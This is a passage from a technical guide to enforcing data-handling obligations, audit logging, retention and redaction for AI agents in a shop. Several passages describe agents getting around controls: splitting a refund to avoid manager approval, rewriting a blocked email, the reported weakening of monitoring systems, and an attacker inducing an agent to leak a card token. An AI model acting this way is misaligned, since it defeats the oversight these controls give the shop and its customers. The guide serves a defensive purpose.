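Tools from other companies raise a similar problem. An MCP server can attach annotations to its tools, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing or `destructiveHint` for one that may delete something. A developer could easily mistake these for conditions every client must respect. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification treats them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server could label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The documentation for a Java library for the protocol, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

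In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote that annotations "aren't enforcement". For a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data, they recommend network controls or a sandbox. Custom fields offer even less protection than annotations. The shop's server could add its own metadata marking the card number as confidential, but an off-the-shelf client will not read a field it was not built to recognize. Users also routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so a record from the shop's server can end up in an email tool that another company runs.

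GitHub and OpenAI have drafted annotations for trust and sensitivity. A client could use these to detect that a session contains private data and require approval before anything leaves the session, but developers would still have to program the client to do so.

### An obligation passed to the model as text

A gateway without a masking handler could add a line to the tool's result, such as "Obligation: do not reveal the card number." This would not mask the number, because the model would receive it along with the instruction.

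The text of other obligations may not even reach the model. A Claude Code hook can insert text into the model's context, but Anthropic documents a limit of 10,000 characters. Claude Code saves longer text to a file and gives Claude the path and a preview of at most 2,000 characters. Claude can open the file, but Claude Code does not instruct it to, so an obligation on the last page of a long policy could easily go unread.

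An obligation phrased as a strict order may also work less well than a plain statement. Text that resembles a system command from outside can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data. Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context. Anthropic advises developers to write such text as statements of fact.

Text can also become outdated. When a user resumes an earlier session, Claude Code replays the saved text from hooks instead of rerunning them for past turns. A message such as "400 euros left in today's refund budget" would be wrong if the user resumed the session the next morning.

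Text still works for advice. For anything the shop relies on, Anthropic offers hooks, which run without the model having to invoke them.

### Forty gateways, five without the handler

Suppose the shop has grown and now runs 40 gateways, which share 40,000 `get_customer` calls a day equally. Each handles 1,000 calls. The shop publishes `x-shop.mask`, but five of the gateways missed the update and have no handler for it. They receive

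5 × 1,000 = 5,000

calls a day, or 12.5% of the total. What happens to those calls depends on how the five gateways treat an unknown obligation.

| Calls per day | Gateways ignore it | Gateways refuse the call |
|---|---|---|
| Record returned with the number masked | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Record returned with the full number | 5,000 | 0 |
| Call refused with an error | 0 | 5,000 |

In both cases, the decision log shows 40,000 allowed calls, each with a masking obligation. If the five gateways ignore the obligation, a test at one randomly chosen gateway still has an 87.5% chance of passing, and agents will have received 35,000 unmasked records by the end of a week.

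The share of customers affected can be much higher than 12.5%, because agents may read the same record several times. If each call goes to a random gateway, the chance that at least one of five reads is unmasked is

1 − (35/40)⁵ ≈ 0.49

So almost half of the customers whose records agents read five times would have their card number exposed at least once.

Refusing the calls prevents this, but 5,000 calls a day then fail on the first attempt. The agent can retry them, since reading a record twice does no harm. With random routing, only one in eight of the retries, or 625 a day, would reach a gateway without the handler. But retries also make the fault harder to notice, because most customers get their answer on the second attempt and never complain, so the shop needs an alert that counts refusals.

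Some developers prefer to let calls through when an error occurs. *Design Decisions*, which documents a set of hooks that send prompts and responses to a security scanner, states that every error leads to "allow". It argues that it is unacceptable for an infrastructure problem to stop a developer's work, and that scanning is "a guardrail, not a gate". This is reasonable for an extra layer of protection, but not for an obligation.

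Refusal causes disruption. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a Cursor user had switched on `failClosed`. When a fault in Cursor kept the hook's script from starting, the setting blocked the agent's shell commands. Cursor found the cause, released a fix and advised the user to keep the setting on. With the default setting, the same fault would have let the commands run unchecked, and the user might never have reported it.

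### Who is responsible at each boundary

The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish between a hint, which is still useful if some servers get it wrong, and a contract, whose value depends on its being true. They think contracts belong in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Masking a card number clearly needs a contract, and someone must be responsible for it at every step. A workable rule is that whoever holds the data remains responsible for the obligation until the next system has accepted both the data and the obligation.

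| Boundary | Who is responsible | What the two sides should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to decision point | The policy's author | The obligation's type, version and parameters |
| Decision point to gateway | The gateway's team, including for the client library it chose | The gateway reads the whole decision and refuses what it does not recognize |
| Gateway to handler | The gateway's team | What happens after a crash, a timeout or an invalid reply |
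| Proxy or cache along the way | Its operator | Which fields it must pass on unchanged, and how long it may store an answer |
| Agent to sub-agent | The team that runs the agent's host software | Which data a sub-agent may receive, and who enforces the conditions on them |
| Shop to another company | The shop until the company accepts the conditions, then the company for its own copies | Deadlines, evidence, onward transfers and the remedy for a breach |

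The model is not responsible for any of these steps.

The last boundary needs the most detail, since the shop cannot inspect the other company's systems. Suppose the shop sends customers' addresses to a printing company that mails its apology letters. The message with each address could include these terms:

```yaml
data: customer.address
obligation: x-shop.delete_after/1
params: {days: 30, starting: on_receipt}
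if_unsupported: reject_the_address
onward_transfer: only_with_the_same_obligation
evidence: deletion_report_within_2_days
```

The `if_unsupported` line requires the printer's software to reject an address it cannot delete on time. The `onward_transfer` line extends the 30-day limit to any subcontractor that receives the address. If no deletion report arrives by day 32, the shop knows to ask the printer. The two companies should also agree that the printer will give notice before it removes or replaces its deletion handler, because doing so could stop deletions even if the shop's policy stays the same.

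Some of the terms are too complicated to put in a message. Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry, uses a constraint named `FrameworkAgreement` whose only permitted value is `DataExchangeGovernance:1.0`. Software can easily check this value, but the commitments it refers to are in a legal document that the provider and the recipient accept as the basis of their agreement. The shop and the printer could do the same, and their document should define "delete" precisely, including whether it covers backups and printed letters returned as undeliverable.

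## Audit records and how long to keep them

An auditor could not tell from the forty gateways' decision log which agents had received full card numbers. A `log` obligation should produce a record from which someone who was not there can work out why the shop allowed a refund and what happened next. The shop must also decide how long to keep the record. A customer may dispute a refund months later, but data protection law does not let the shop keep personal data forever.

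### What a record must contain

For the 180-euro refund, the shop could store one entry before the payment and another after it:

```json
{
  "entry": 1, "kind": "intention", "decision_id": "dec-7041",
  "time": "2026-09-01T10:15:02Z",
  "request": {"agent": "support-agent", "user": "alice@example.com",
              "action": "issue_refund", "order": "A-5531", "amount": "180.00"},
  "verdict": "allow", "reason": "within_refund_limit",
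  "obligations": ["log/1", "mask/1", "reserve/1", "retain/1"],
  "policy": "sha256:6c1e...",
  "state": {"daily_budget": "1000.00", "already_committed": "720.00"},
  "approver": null
}
{
  "entry": 2, "kind": "result", "decision_id": "dec-7041",
  "time": "2026-09-01T10:15:04Z",
  "outcome": "paid", "receipt": "R-8812"
}
```

An auditor who has the policy can repeat the decision from these entries. The amount is under the 200-euro limit, and 720 + 180 = 900 euros, which is within the daily budget, so "allow" was correct. Without any one of the fields, a question stays open:

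| Part of the record | What an auditor could not determine without it |
|---|---|
| Request | Whether the agent asked for 180 euros or the tool paid out more than it asked for |
| Verdict and obligations | Whether the gateway did what the decision point required |
| Reason | Which rule settled the matter, especially after a denial |
| Policy version | Whether the limit was 200 euros on that day |
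| State at the time | Whether the daily budget had room for another 180 euros |
| Approver | Who allowed a refund above the limit, and when |
| Outcome | Whether any money moved |

The gateway's handler writes the entries but does not have the policy version or the budget, so the decision point has to send both with its decision. For a 250-euro refund, the approver field would hold the manager's name, the time and ideally a reference to what the manager saw before approving.

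The policy version is easy to neglect because many systems overwrite the old policy when somebody changes it. Saha describes an operator who loosens a policy, acts, and then restores it, which leaves no trace in a log that holds only verdicts. The AADP draft therefore requires every entry to identify its policy, preferably by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the policy's text that changes with even a small edit. It also requires the operator to keep each policy as long as any entry refers to it. If somebody raised the refund limit to 500 euros for an hour, the entries from that hour would have a different policy hash.

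Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, state the cost of a missing field as a general result. Let F be the fields needed to check a rule π, and L the log. Then

some field in F appears in no relevant entry of L ⇒ π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable", which is the result when the auditor cannot establish either compliance or a violation, no matter how many events the log holds. For example, if the log has no approver field, the auditor cannot tell whether managers approved the large refunds, even with a million entries.

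Refused requests belong in the log too. In an example from the same paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the run was normal or an attempt to get around the policy. In the shop, the agent might ask for 250 euros, learn that a manager must approve, and then request two refunds of 125 euros on the same order. Each smaller refund looks harmless unless the auditor can also see the first request.

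#### How much detail to store

*Authorization Decision Log 1.0.0* (Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe, 2026), a Dutch government standard that was out for consultation in April 2026, defines four levels of detail. Level 1 has the request and the response. Level 2 adds the policy version, level 3 the information the policy used, and level 4 the configuration of the decision software. The refund needs level 3 because the budget rule depends on the day's earlier refunds. Level 4 is useful if the shop expects to rerun old decisions on the same software, but it takes considerably more work.

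When the source keeps its own history, Hofman and colleagues prefer to store a reference, such as the version number of a policy in a code repository, rather than a copy. This saves space and avoids a second copy of personal data, but the reference is useless once the source deletes that version. If the shop's budget table holds only the current total, the shop should copy the figure into the entry, as in the example above.

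Ordinary monitoring tools are a poor substitute for such a log because they often keep only a sample of requests. The Dutch standard requires a record of every decision, regardless of the sampling setting, and recommends a new record each time a gateway reuses a cached decision. It also distinguishes a denial, which is a normal result, from an error that prevented the decision point from deciding. To match entries in different systems, Trimpe's *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* has the gateway attach an identifier to its request, which the decision point must return with the response.

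AADP requests also include a rationale, such as "user asked to settle invoice 8841". The model usually writes this text, so Saha allows it as evidence but not as an input to the decision. An auditor should treat it as the agent's account of its reasons, not as proof of them.

### Intention first, result afterwards

The gateway needs to write more than one entry per refund. If it wrote only one, after the payment, a crash in between would leave the customer with 180 euros and the shop with no record. A single entry written before the payment could list as paid a refund that the payment provider then rejected.

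The first entry protects the shop only if it survives the crash. Saha requires the intention to be in durable storage before the decision point returns permission, and Hofman and colleagues recommend the same. They leave each organization to define "durable", which could mean a confirmed write to the local disk or copies on several machines.

If the audit log records an intention but no result, the outcome is unknown. The gateway may have crashed before it contacted the payment provider, or the provider may have paid and its reply got lost. Trying again could therefore make the payment twice. Saha forbids the gateway from repeating the action unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect.

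The shop can make such cases easier to settle by sending `dec-7041` to the payment provider as an idempotency key, a reference by which the provider recognizes a repeated request and pays only once. A scheduled job can then look for intentions that have had no result for, say, five minutes:

1. It asks the provider for the payment with the reference `dec-7041`.
2. If the provider has paid, the job appends a result entry, "paid, confirmed later".
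3. If the provider confirms that it has not paid and will not accept the old request any more, the job appends "not paid", and the shop can release the reserved 180 euros.
4. If the provider does not answer, the job leaves the case open and alerts a person.

The job never changes the original entry. The opposite mismatch, a payment at the provider with no intention in the log, is more serious because either somebody paid a refund without going through the gateway or the log has lost an entry.

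#### When the log is unavailable

If the gateway cannot store a record of the intended refund anywhere, it should refuse the refund. It need not refuse refunds during an outage of the central log server if it stores entries locally and forwards them later, which Hofman and colleagues describe as common. Forwarding sometimes delivers an entry twice, so the central log must detect duplicates, for example by their identifiers.

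The shop should alert somebody once forwarding has failed for a few minutes, rather than wait until the buffer is full. Until the entries leave the machine, an intruder could alter them or the disk could fail. Both are larger risks than running out of disk space, which is rarely a problem. A gateway that handles 1,000 calls a day and writes two 2-kilobyte entries for each needs about 4 megabytes a day, so a 100-megabyte buffer would last 25 days.

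The decision point may have the same trouble with its own records. If it does, the gateway should treat it as unreachable. Saha advises against reporting the failure as an ordinary denial, because staff would think a policy had denied the request when in fact the system was broken.

If the log fails after the payment, the gateway should keep the result entry on its own disk until it can forward it.

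### Append-only storage and hash chains

In append-only storage, the gateway may add entries but not change or delete them. The shop can enforce this with database permissions or storage that physically or contractually blocks overwriting. An administrator with enough access may still be able to edit the files. A hash chain makes such an edit visible but does not prevent it.

Each entry's hash covers the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it:

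hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of text. In this example, four characters stand in for the 64 of a real SHA-256 hash:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention: refund 180 euros on order A-5531 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Result: paid, receipt R-8812 | 3fa1 | b72c |
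| 3 | Intention: refund 40 euros on order A-5540 | b72c | 09de |

Suppose an employee steals 100 euros and hides the theft by changing the 180 in entry 1 to 80. The hash of entry 1 changes from 3fa1 to, say, c490, but entry 2 still refers to 3fa1, so a checking program finds the mismatch. If the employee deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 still refers to b72c, which is not the hash of any remaining entry.

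A patient employee could recompute every hash after the change. The new chain would be consistent, but it would end in something other than 09de. Deleting only entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a perfect chain. Both changes come to light only if somebody outside the employee's reach has a copy of the last hash. The shop could send that hash every hour to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. An auditor then runs a check like this:

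```python
prev = "0000"
for entry in log:
    assert entry.previous_hash == prev      # nothing removed in between
    prev = sha256(prev + entry.content)
    assert entry.own_hash == prev           # nothing altered
assert prev == hash_from_timestamp_service  # nothing recomputed or cut off
```

Nian and colleagues rank such protections from 0 to 3: no protection (0), append-only storage (1), a hash chain (2), and digital signatures on entries or batches of entries (3). Signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. For a small organization, a hash chain timestamped hourly by an outside party is probably enough.

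### Two designs for agent logs

*Auditable Agents*, a position paper from April 2026, lists five requirements for an audit: a record of what happened, the context, enough information to check the rules, a chain of responsibility, and protection against tampering. Three sets of results support its argument.

A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are security weaknesses, not logging faults, so they are little direct evidence of whether an auditor could reconstruct what an agent did.

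The second set concerns Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These figures include the policy check and a network round trip as well as the log entry, so logging alone should take less time. A customer already waiting a second or more for a language model would not notice the delay.

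The researchers also tested whether an auditor could tell agents apart without a log. Their method hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes. With all agent identifiers removed, it reached 21.5% to 24.5% agent-level attribution, against at most 4.2% for the methods they compared it with. That may give an investigator a lead, but it is too low to settle a dispute over a refund.

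Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. The delay they measured is their most useful figure because it counters the common objection that careful logging slows agents down. Other groups should still repeat the measurement.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design published in August, starts from the permission instead of the log. A person or company signs a mandate that lists which tools an agent may use, within what limits and until when. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate. In the shop, the head of customer service could sign a mandate that lets the agent issue refunds of up to 200 euros automatically, requires a person to confirm larger ones, and caps the total at 1,000 euros a day.

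Each log entry refers to the exact mandate and includes the result of every check, the outcome and a chained hash. An auditor can therefore see who authorized this kind of refund and which software allowed it. The proxy periodically combines the entries into a single hash and has an outside service timestamp it. Racioppi concedes that the operator could still suppress an entry between two timestamps. Shorter intervals are therefore safer but cost more.

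Racioppi describes Mandato as under construction, so its figures are targets. The specification has more than 170 requirements and 22 use cases. It calls for a log entry for every call, even when components crash, and a test of how long an outsider needs to verify a million entries. For 95% of automatically allowed calls, the added delay should be at most 5% of a tool's median running time. Figures from Aegis, a different system, suggest that this is realistic for slower tools. Aegis added at most 14.7 milliseconds to 95% of calls, which would meet the target for any tool with a median running time of at least 294 milliseconds.

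### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains, so if the gateway pays a refund and never writes an entry, every hash still matches. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists similar limits for other techniques. A signature shows which key signed an entry, but not that the signer had the authority to act. An outside timestamp cannot show that the log is complete.

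In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had accessed it. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log did not show the access, according to Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read confidential files without the log showing it. It could also happen by accident, since Korman noticed it while trying to produce log entries for a product test.

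According to Korman, Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers had nothing to install. It also told Korman it had no plans to notify them. Korman objected that companies use these logs in investigations and lawsuits and to meet legal duties. The objection is sound, because repairing the software does not restore the missing information. A company that used Copilot before the fix could have relied on an incomplete log without knowing. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

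The log probably still had entries, but with information missing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) places the gap in the contents of the audit events, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Someone who only counted entries might therefore have found nothing wrong. A useful check has to confirm that the important fields, such as the file name, are present.

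#### Measuring what is missing

Brömme proposes a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should be in the log, and M is the number of those for which the log has a valid entry. N must come from a source other than the log. If the payment provider's statement lists 40 refunds for Monday and the shop has valid entries for 38, C is 38/40 = 0.95 and two refunds need an explanation. If the shop took N from its own log, it would get 38/38 = 1 and miss them. For customer records, the database's list of queries could supply N. Even C = 1 does not prove that the log is complete, because an event may be missing from both sources.

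The agent should not help produce these records. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, which is one more reason to deny agents access to logging. The Copilot fault also suggests that a log should not depend on how an assistant phrases its answer. In the shop, the gateway receives each call directly, so it can log a read whether or not the agent mentions it to the customer.

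The agent's credentials should not give it access to the log, the gateway's settings or the keys that sign entries. Brömme recommends that different parts of an organization run the agents and the evidence system. A small company can get some of the same protection by using separate keys and an outside service that keeps copies of the hashes.

### Payload and metadata

The shop can set different retention periods for parts of a record by separating the payload from the metadata. The payload includes the customer's messages and the text of the receipt, and the metadata includes the decision's identifier, the time, the amount and the verdict. Most of the personal detail is in the payload, but the metadata is enough to answer most questions about whether the agent followed the rules.

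Redaction before the first write must cover more than card numbers, because a customer may type a medical detail into a free-text field, which the agent then copies into its call.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the shop can store the payload in a separate database and only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the payload, and the chain still verifies. Mandato similarly logs only a hash of each sensitive value in a tool call, and the company can reveal the value later if an auditor needs it.

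A plain hash can reveal a short value. An order number made of one letter and four digits has only 260,000 possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. The shop should add a long random value before computing the hash, store that value with the payload, and delete the two together.

Metadata eventually has to be deleted too. Once the first two entries in the example chain expire, the shop can delete them and keep b72c, the hash that the third entry needs. Saha's draft forbids deleting entries but also refers to how long an operator retains them. A sensible reading is that nobody may delete an entry before its scheduled deletion date.

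### Duties to keep and duties to delete

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on logs, all for high-risk AI systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk system to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

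These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas where these systems are used. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties will now apply from 2 August 2028.

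An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't a high-risk system. That could change if the shop also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because this may count as credit assessment. From December 2027, the shop would then have to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the shop. Under Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data that identify a person only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the shop must justify its own. Hofman and colleagues suggest keeping debugging logs for months and audit logs for years, then deleting them automatically. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data, so staff must be able to search the log for one person. An internal customer number is enough for this, so the entries don't need names.

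The two kinds of duty conflict less than they first appear to, because the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. If a customer asks the shop to delete everything, these exceptions let it keep the accounting entry for the refund but not the chat about the coffee machine. They cover only particular data kept for particular reasons, so a company can't rely on them just because it wants complete logs.

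#### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends deletion because somebody may need the data as evidence. Suppose a customer's lawyer writes on 20 August 2027 that the 180 euros never arrived, and the log entries are due for deletion on 1 September. An authorized person places a hold on decision `dec-7041`, and the deletion job skips that decision's entries.

The hold should identify the case, the data it covers, the person responsible and a review date. Without a review date, holds tend to stay in place after the disputes end. If this dispute ends in January 2028, the job deletes the entries on its next run, because their normal deletion date has already passed. A hold cannot restore deleted entries. If the lawyer had written on 20 September, the entries would already have been gone. Before settling on 365 days, the shop should therefore check how long customers have to bring a claim.

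A hold on one entry in a chain can require the shop to keep later entries too, because an auditor needs them to connect the held entry to the next outside timestamp. If the shop starts a new chain every day, it can keep one day's metadata and delete the rest on time, but it still keeps some other customers' order numbers too long. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left. An auditor can then verify a single entry among 1,000 with about ten other hashes and none of the other entries' contents. Mandato uses this structure for its timestamped batches.

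### A retention schedule for one refund

The shop paid the 180 euros on 1 September 2026. Some of the retention periods below come from its existing policies, and it would have to justify its choice of 90 days for chat messages.

| Data | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full card number | Never stored | Neither the agent nor an auditor needs it |
| Address in the agent's case notes | 1 October 2026 | The 30-day deletion policy |
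| Chat messages and the agent's explanation | 30 November 2026 | 90 days to deal with complaints and faults |
| Both log entries and the masked receipt | 1 September 2027 | The `retain` obligation of 365 days |
| The policy version behind the decision | 365 days after the last decision made under it | Auditors need it to repeat the decision |
| Order number, amount and date in the accounts | The end of the period in national tax law | A legal duty to keep accounts |
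| Hashes with outside timestamps | As long as any entry they protect | They show that nobody altered the log |

The shop usually has to keep the policy version longer than the refund's own entries. If the shop replaced this policy on 1 December 2026, the last refund under it could date from 30 November, so the shop would have to keep the policy until 30 November 2027.

Backups can keep data past its scheduled deletion date without anyone noticing. If the shop keeps each nightly backup for 35 days and deletes the address on 1 October, the previous night's backup will still contain it until 4 November, 64 days after the refund. If the 30-day limit is meant to include backups, the shop could keep each backup for only seven days and delete the address from the case notes on day 23.

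The deletion job needs its own log, with the date, the type of data and the number of items deleted, but not the data itself. The job should also run after every restore from a backup, because the restore brings back addresses that the shop had already deleted.

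## Redacting and masking data

The retention schedule lists full card numbers as "never stored", so the shop has to remove them from receipts, customer records and chat messages before any other component stores or reads them. Redaction means removing or disguising such data. Masking is a form of redaction that hides part of a value.

### What a redaction obligation must specify

A handler needs to know which class of data to protect, where to find the data, how to change it and by when. The shop's `mask` obligation specifies all of these except the class. It names a single field, so it doesn't protect a card number that a customer types into the chat. To protect that number, the shop needs a second obligation that covers payment data in general. This obligation would name a detector, a program that searches text for such data, instead of a field.

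A redaction obligation also has to specify the exact transformation. limecloud's draft distinguishes a deterministic hash, a reversible token, an irreversible mask and the removal of a field or range. A handler that receives only the instruction "hide the email address" could permanently delete the address or replace it with a reversible token.

Data for an agent usually have to be redacted or masked before they enter the model's context, which is the text the model receives with each call: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. Once a card number is in that text, the company that runs the model has received it, and the host normally sends it again with every later call in the session. The model can also copy it into an email or a search query. If the shop masks only the final answer, so that the customer sees just four digits, the model has still received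 the full number.

### Five ways to hide a value

The methods are easiest to compare on one customer record:

```json
{
  "name": "Maria Lind",
  "email": "maria.lind@example.com",
  "card_number": "4111111111111111",
  "date_of_birth": "1985-03-14"
}
```

| Method | What the agent receives | What it can still do | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | No `card_number` field | Anything that does not involve the card | Nobody, from this copy |
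| Masking | `************1111` | Tell the customer which card gets the refund | Nobody, from the four digits alone |
| Hashing | `email: 9c41e7...` | Recognize the same customer in two records | Anyone who can guess the address and has the key, if there is one |
| Tokenizing | `email: [EMAIL_1]` | Pass the address to the email tool without reading it | Whoever controls the table that links tokens to values |
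| Generalizing | `born: 1980-1989` | Check that the customer is an adult | Nobody directly, though other details may narrow it down |

Two masked copies of the same data can each look safe but together reveal the original. Suppose one system shows the last four digits of a 16-digit card number and another stores a plain hash of the whole number. An attacker who also knows the first six digits, which many cards from the same bank share, has only six left to find. Those six digits have a million combinations, but the card's check digit rules out nine in ten. The attacker can hash each of the remaining 100,000 candidates and compare it with the stored hash, which is even easier than guessing one of the short order numbers in the audit log.

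A secret key prevents this as long as the attacker does not have it. A Go package documented on pkg.go.dev uses such a key, so the same value gets the same placeholder and staff can follow one customer through the logs without seeing an address. If nobody sets a key, the package picks a random one at startup. The same customer then gets a different placeholder after a restart, and staff can no longer match the new log entries to the old ones.

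Tokens suit agents best when a tool needs the real value but the model does not. Obot's *Building with MCP*, a vendor's summary of Anthropic's guidance, gives an example where the model receives `[EMAIL_1]`, `[PHONE_1]` and `[NAME_1]` in place of a customer's details. Ready Tensor's *Securing AI Agent Pipelines* describes an open-source library that keeps the real values in a local vault for one session. The library restores a value only when a tool runs and a policy explicitly permits it.

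That policy has to depend on where the value is going. An attacker who can't read the card number might still get the agent to write `[CARD_1]` in the body of an email, and a library that doesn't check the destination would fill in the number just before sending. The shop should let `[EMAIL_1]` resolve only in the recipient field of its own email tool, and give the agent no card tokens at all.

A variant of tokenizing replaces the real value with a realistic fake, so "Maria Lind" becomes "Clara Holm". The text stays readable, which helps a model that summarizes complaints. Fakes are riskier than obvious tokens when an agent acts on the data. If the host fails to restore the real order number, the refund tool returns an error for `[ORDER_1]`, but it may accept a fake number that belongs to another customer.

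### Where to mask

| Place | What masking there protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| In the database query | Columns that the query leaves out, which then never reach the gateway | Free-text columns, and data from elsewhere, such as the payment provider's receipt |
| At the tool gateway, before the call | Personal data in the call's arguments, before an outside tool receives them | The tool's answer, and tools that the host runs without the gateway |
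| After the tool result | Records and receipts, before they enter the model's context | What customers type, and anything the tool's own server has logged |
| Before output | The people who read the agent's answer | The model's context, and earlier tool calls that contained the data |
| Before logging | Everyone who can read that log | The agent, and any other log, such as the host's debugging file |

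The shop's query for `get_customer` should leave out the card number. Receipts come from another company, so the gateway has to mask them after the tool returns them, and customers' messages need to go through a detector before the first model call. Masking before output is a useful last check, but any sensitive data it catches may already have reached the model, and keeping that data from the model is the most important protection for an agent.

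Ready-made redaction components may check less data than their names suggest. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, which redacts personal data in agents built with the LangChain framework, by default checks only user input, not tool results or output. With those settings, it would catch a card number that a customer typed but miss the one that `get_customer` returned.

Agents that write code can also have a program filter the data where it runs, before anything reaches the model, as Anthropic describes. The shop's agent could write a program that counts this month's refunds above 150 euros and receive only the count. Whatever the program prints still reaches the model, so an error message that includes the offending record would put that record into the context.

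The order of redaction and logging matters for a tool call's arguments as well as its output. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) presents an enforcement algorithm that redacts a tool's output before logging and returning it, but logs the decision before cleaning the call's arguments. This is harmless in their system because the decision log omits the arguments. A shop that copied the algorithm and added the arguments to the log would store any card number that the agent had put in a refund's note.

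### The Copilot label incident

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot caused a filter to miss one of these paths. Companies can attach a sensitivity label, such as Confidential, to an email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. From January, Copilot Chat summarized some labeled emails despite such policies.

According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the exposure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft has not explained the faulty code further.

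Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued a service alert on 3 February and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the fault, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which drew on Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. A day later, the fix had reached most affected environments, according to TechInformed. The fault therefore lasted about four weeks for some customers and possibly longer, since Microsoft did not disclose when it began. Microsoft also did not say how many customers or emails were involved.

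Microsoft told The Stack and ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but that Copilot had not excluded protected content as intended. The claim about access is plausible, because the emails were the users' own. But the companies had set this policy to keep the text away from Copilot, whoever was asking, and it failed to do so.

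The label, the policy and the user's permissions could all be correct while the code that applied them skipped two folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so the failure was easy to test for. After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot by sending a labeled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking about it. Copilot withheld the content but revealed that an internal email on the subject existed. A company that needs to hide even the existence of a project must also exclude such emails from search.

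The opposite mistake is to attach a label and forget to write a policy that uses it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns of files labeled Highly Confidential when no Copilot rule applies to that label. In the shop's terms, those files have a data class but no obligation attached to it.

### Exact fields and uncertain text

Software can find a label or a named field by exact match. If the receipt has a field called `card_number`, the handler can mask it every time. The main danger is a change of format. If the payment provider renames the field to `pan`, a handler that looks for `card_number` passes the receipt on with the number unmasked. It is safer to list the fields the agent may receive and drop all others, because a renamed field is then removed instead of leaked.

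Free text has no such structure. A customer may write "its the visa 4111 1111 11111111 exp nxt yr", and a detector has to recognize the number. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of the personal items in a text that the detector finds. The expected number of misses among N items is

missed = N × (1 − recall)

*Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) tested several tools on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations containing invented names, email addresses, order numbers and similar details, which is close to the shop's situation. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, had a recall of 0.56, so it would miss 4,400 of every 10,000 items, probably partly because a general tool has no rule for one company's order numbers.

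*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared tidy text with text as people type it, including typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation, and reported results for each type of data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 records in 25 languages and separately examined the most sensitive data, such as religion, health and criminal offenses.

| Test | Detector | Recall | Expected misses per 10,000 |
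|---|---|---|---|
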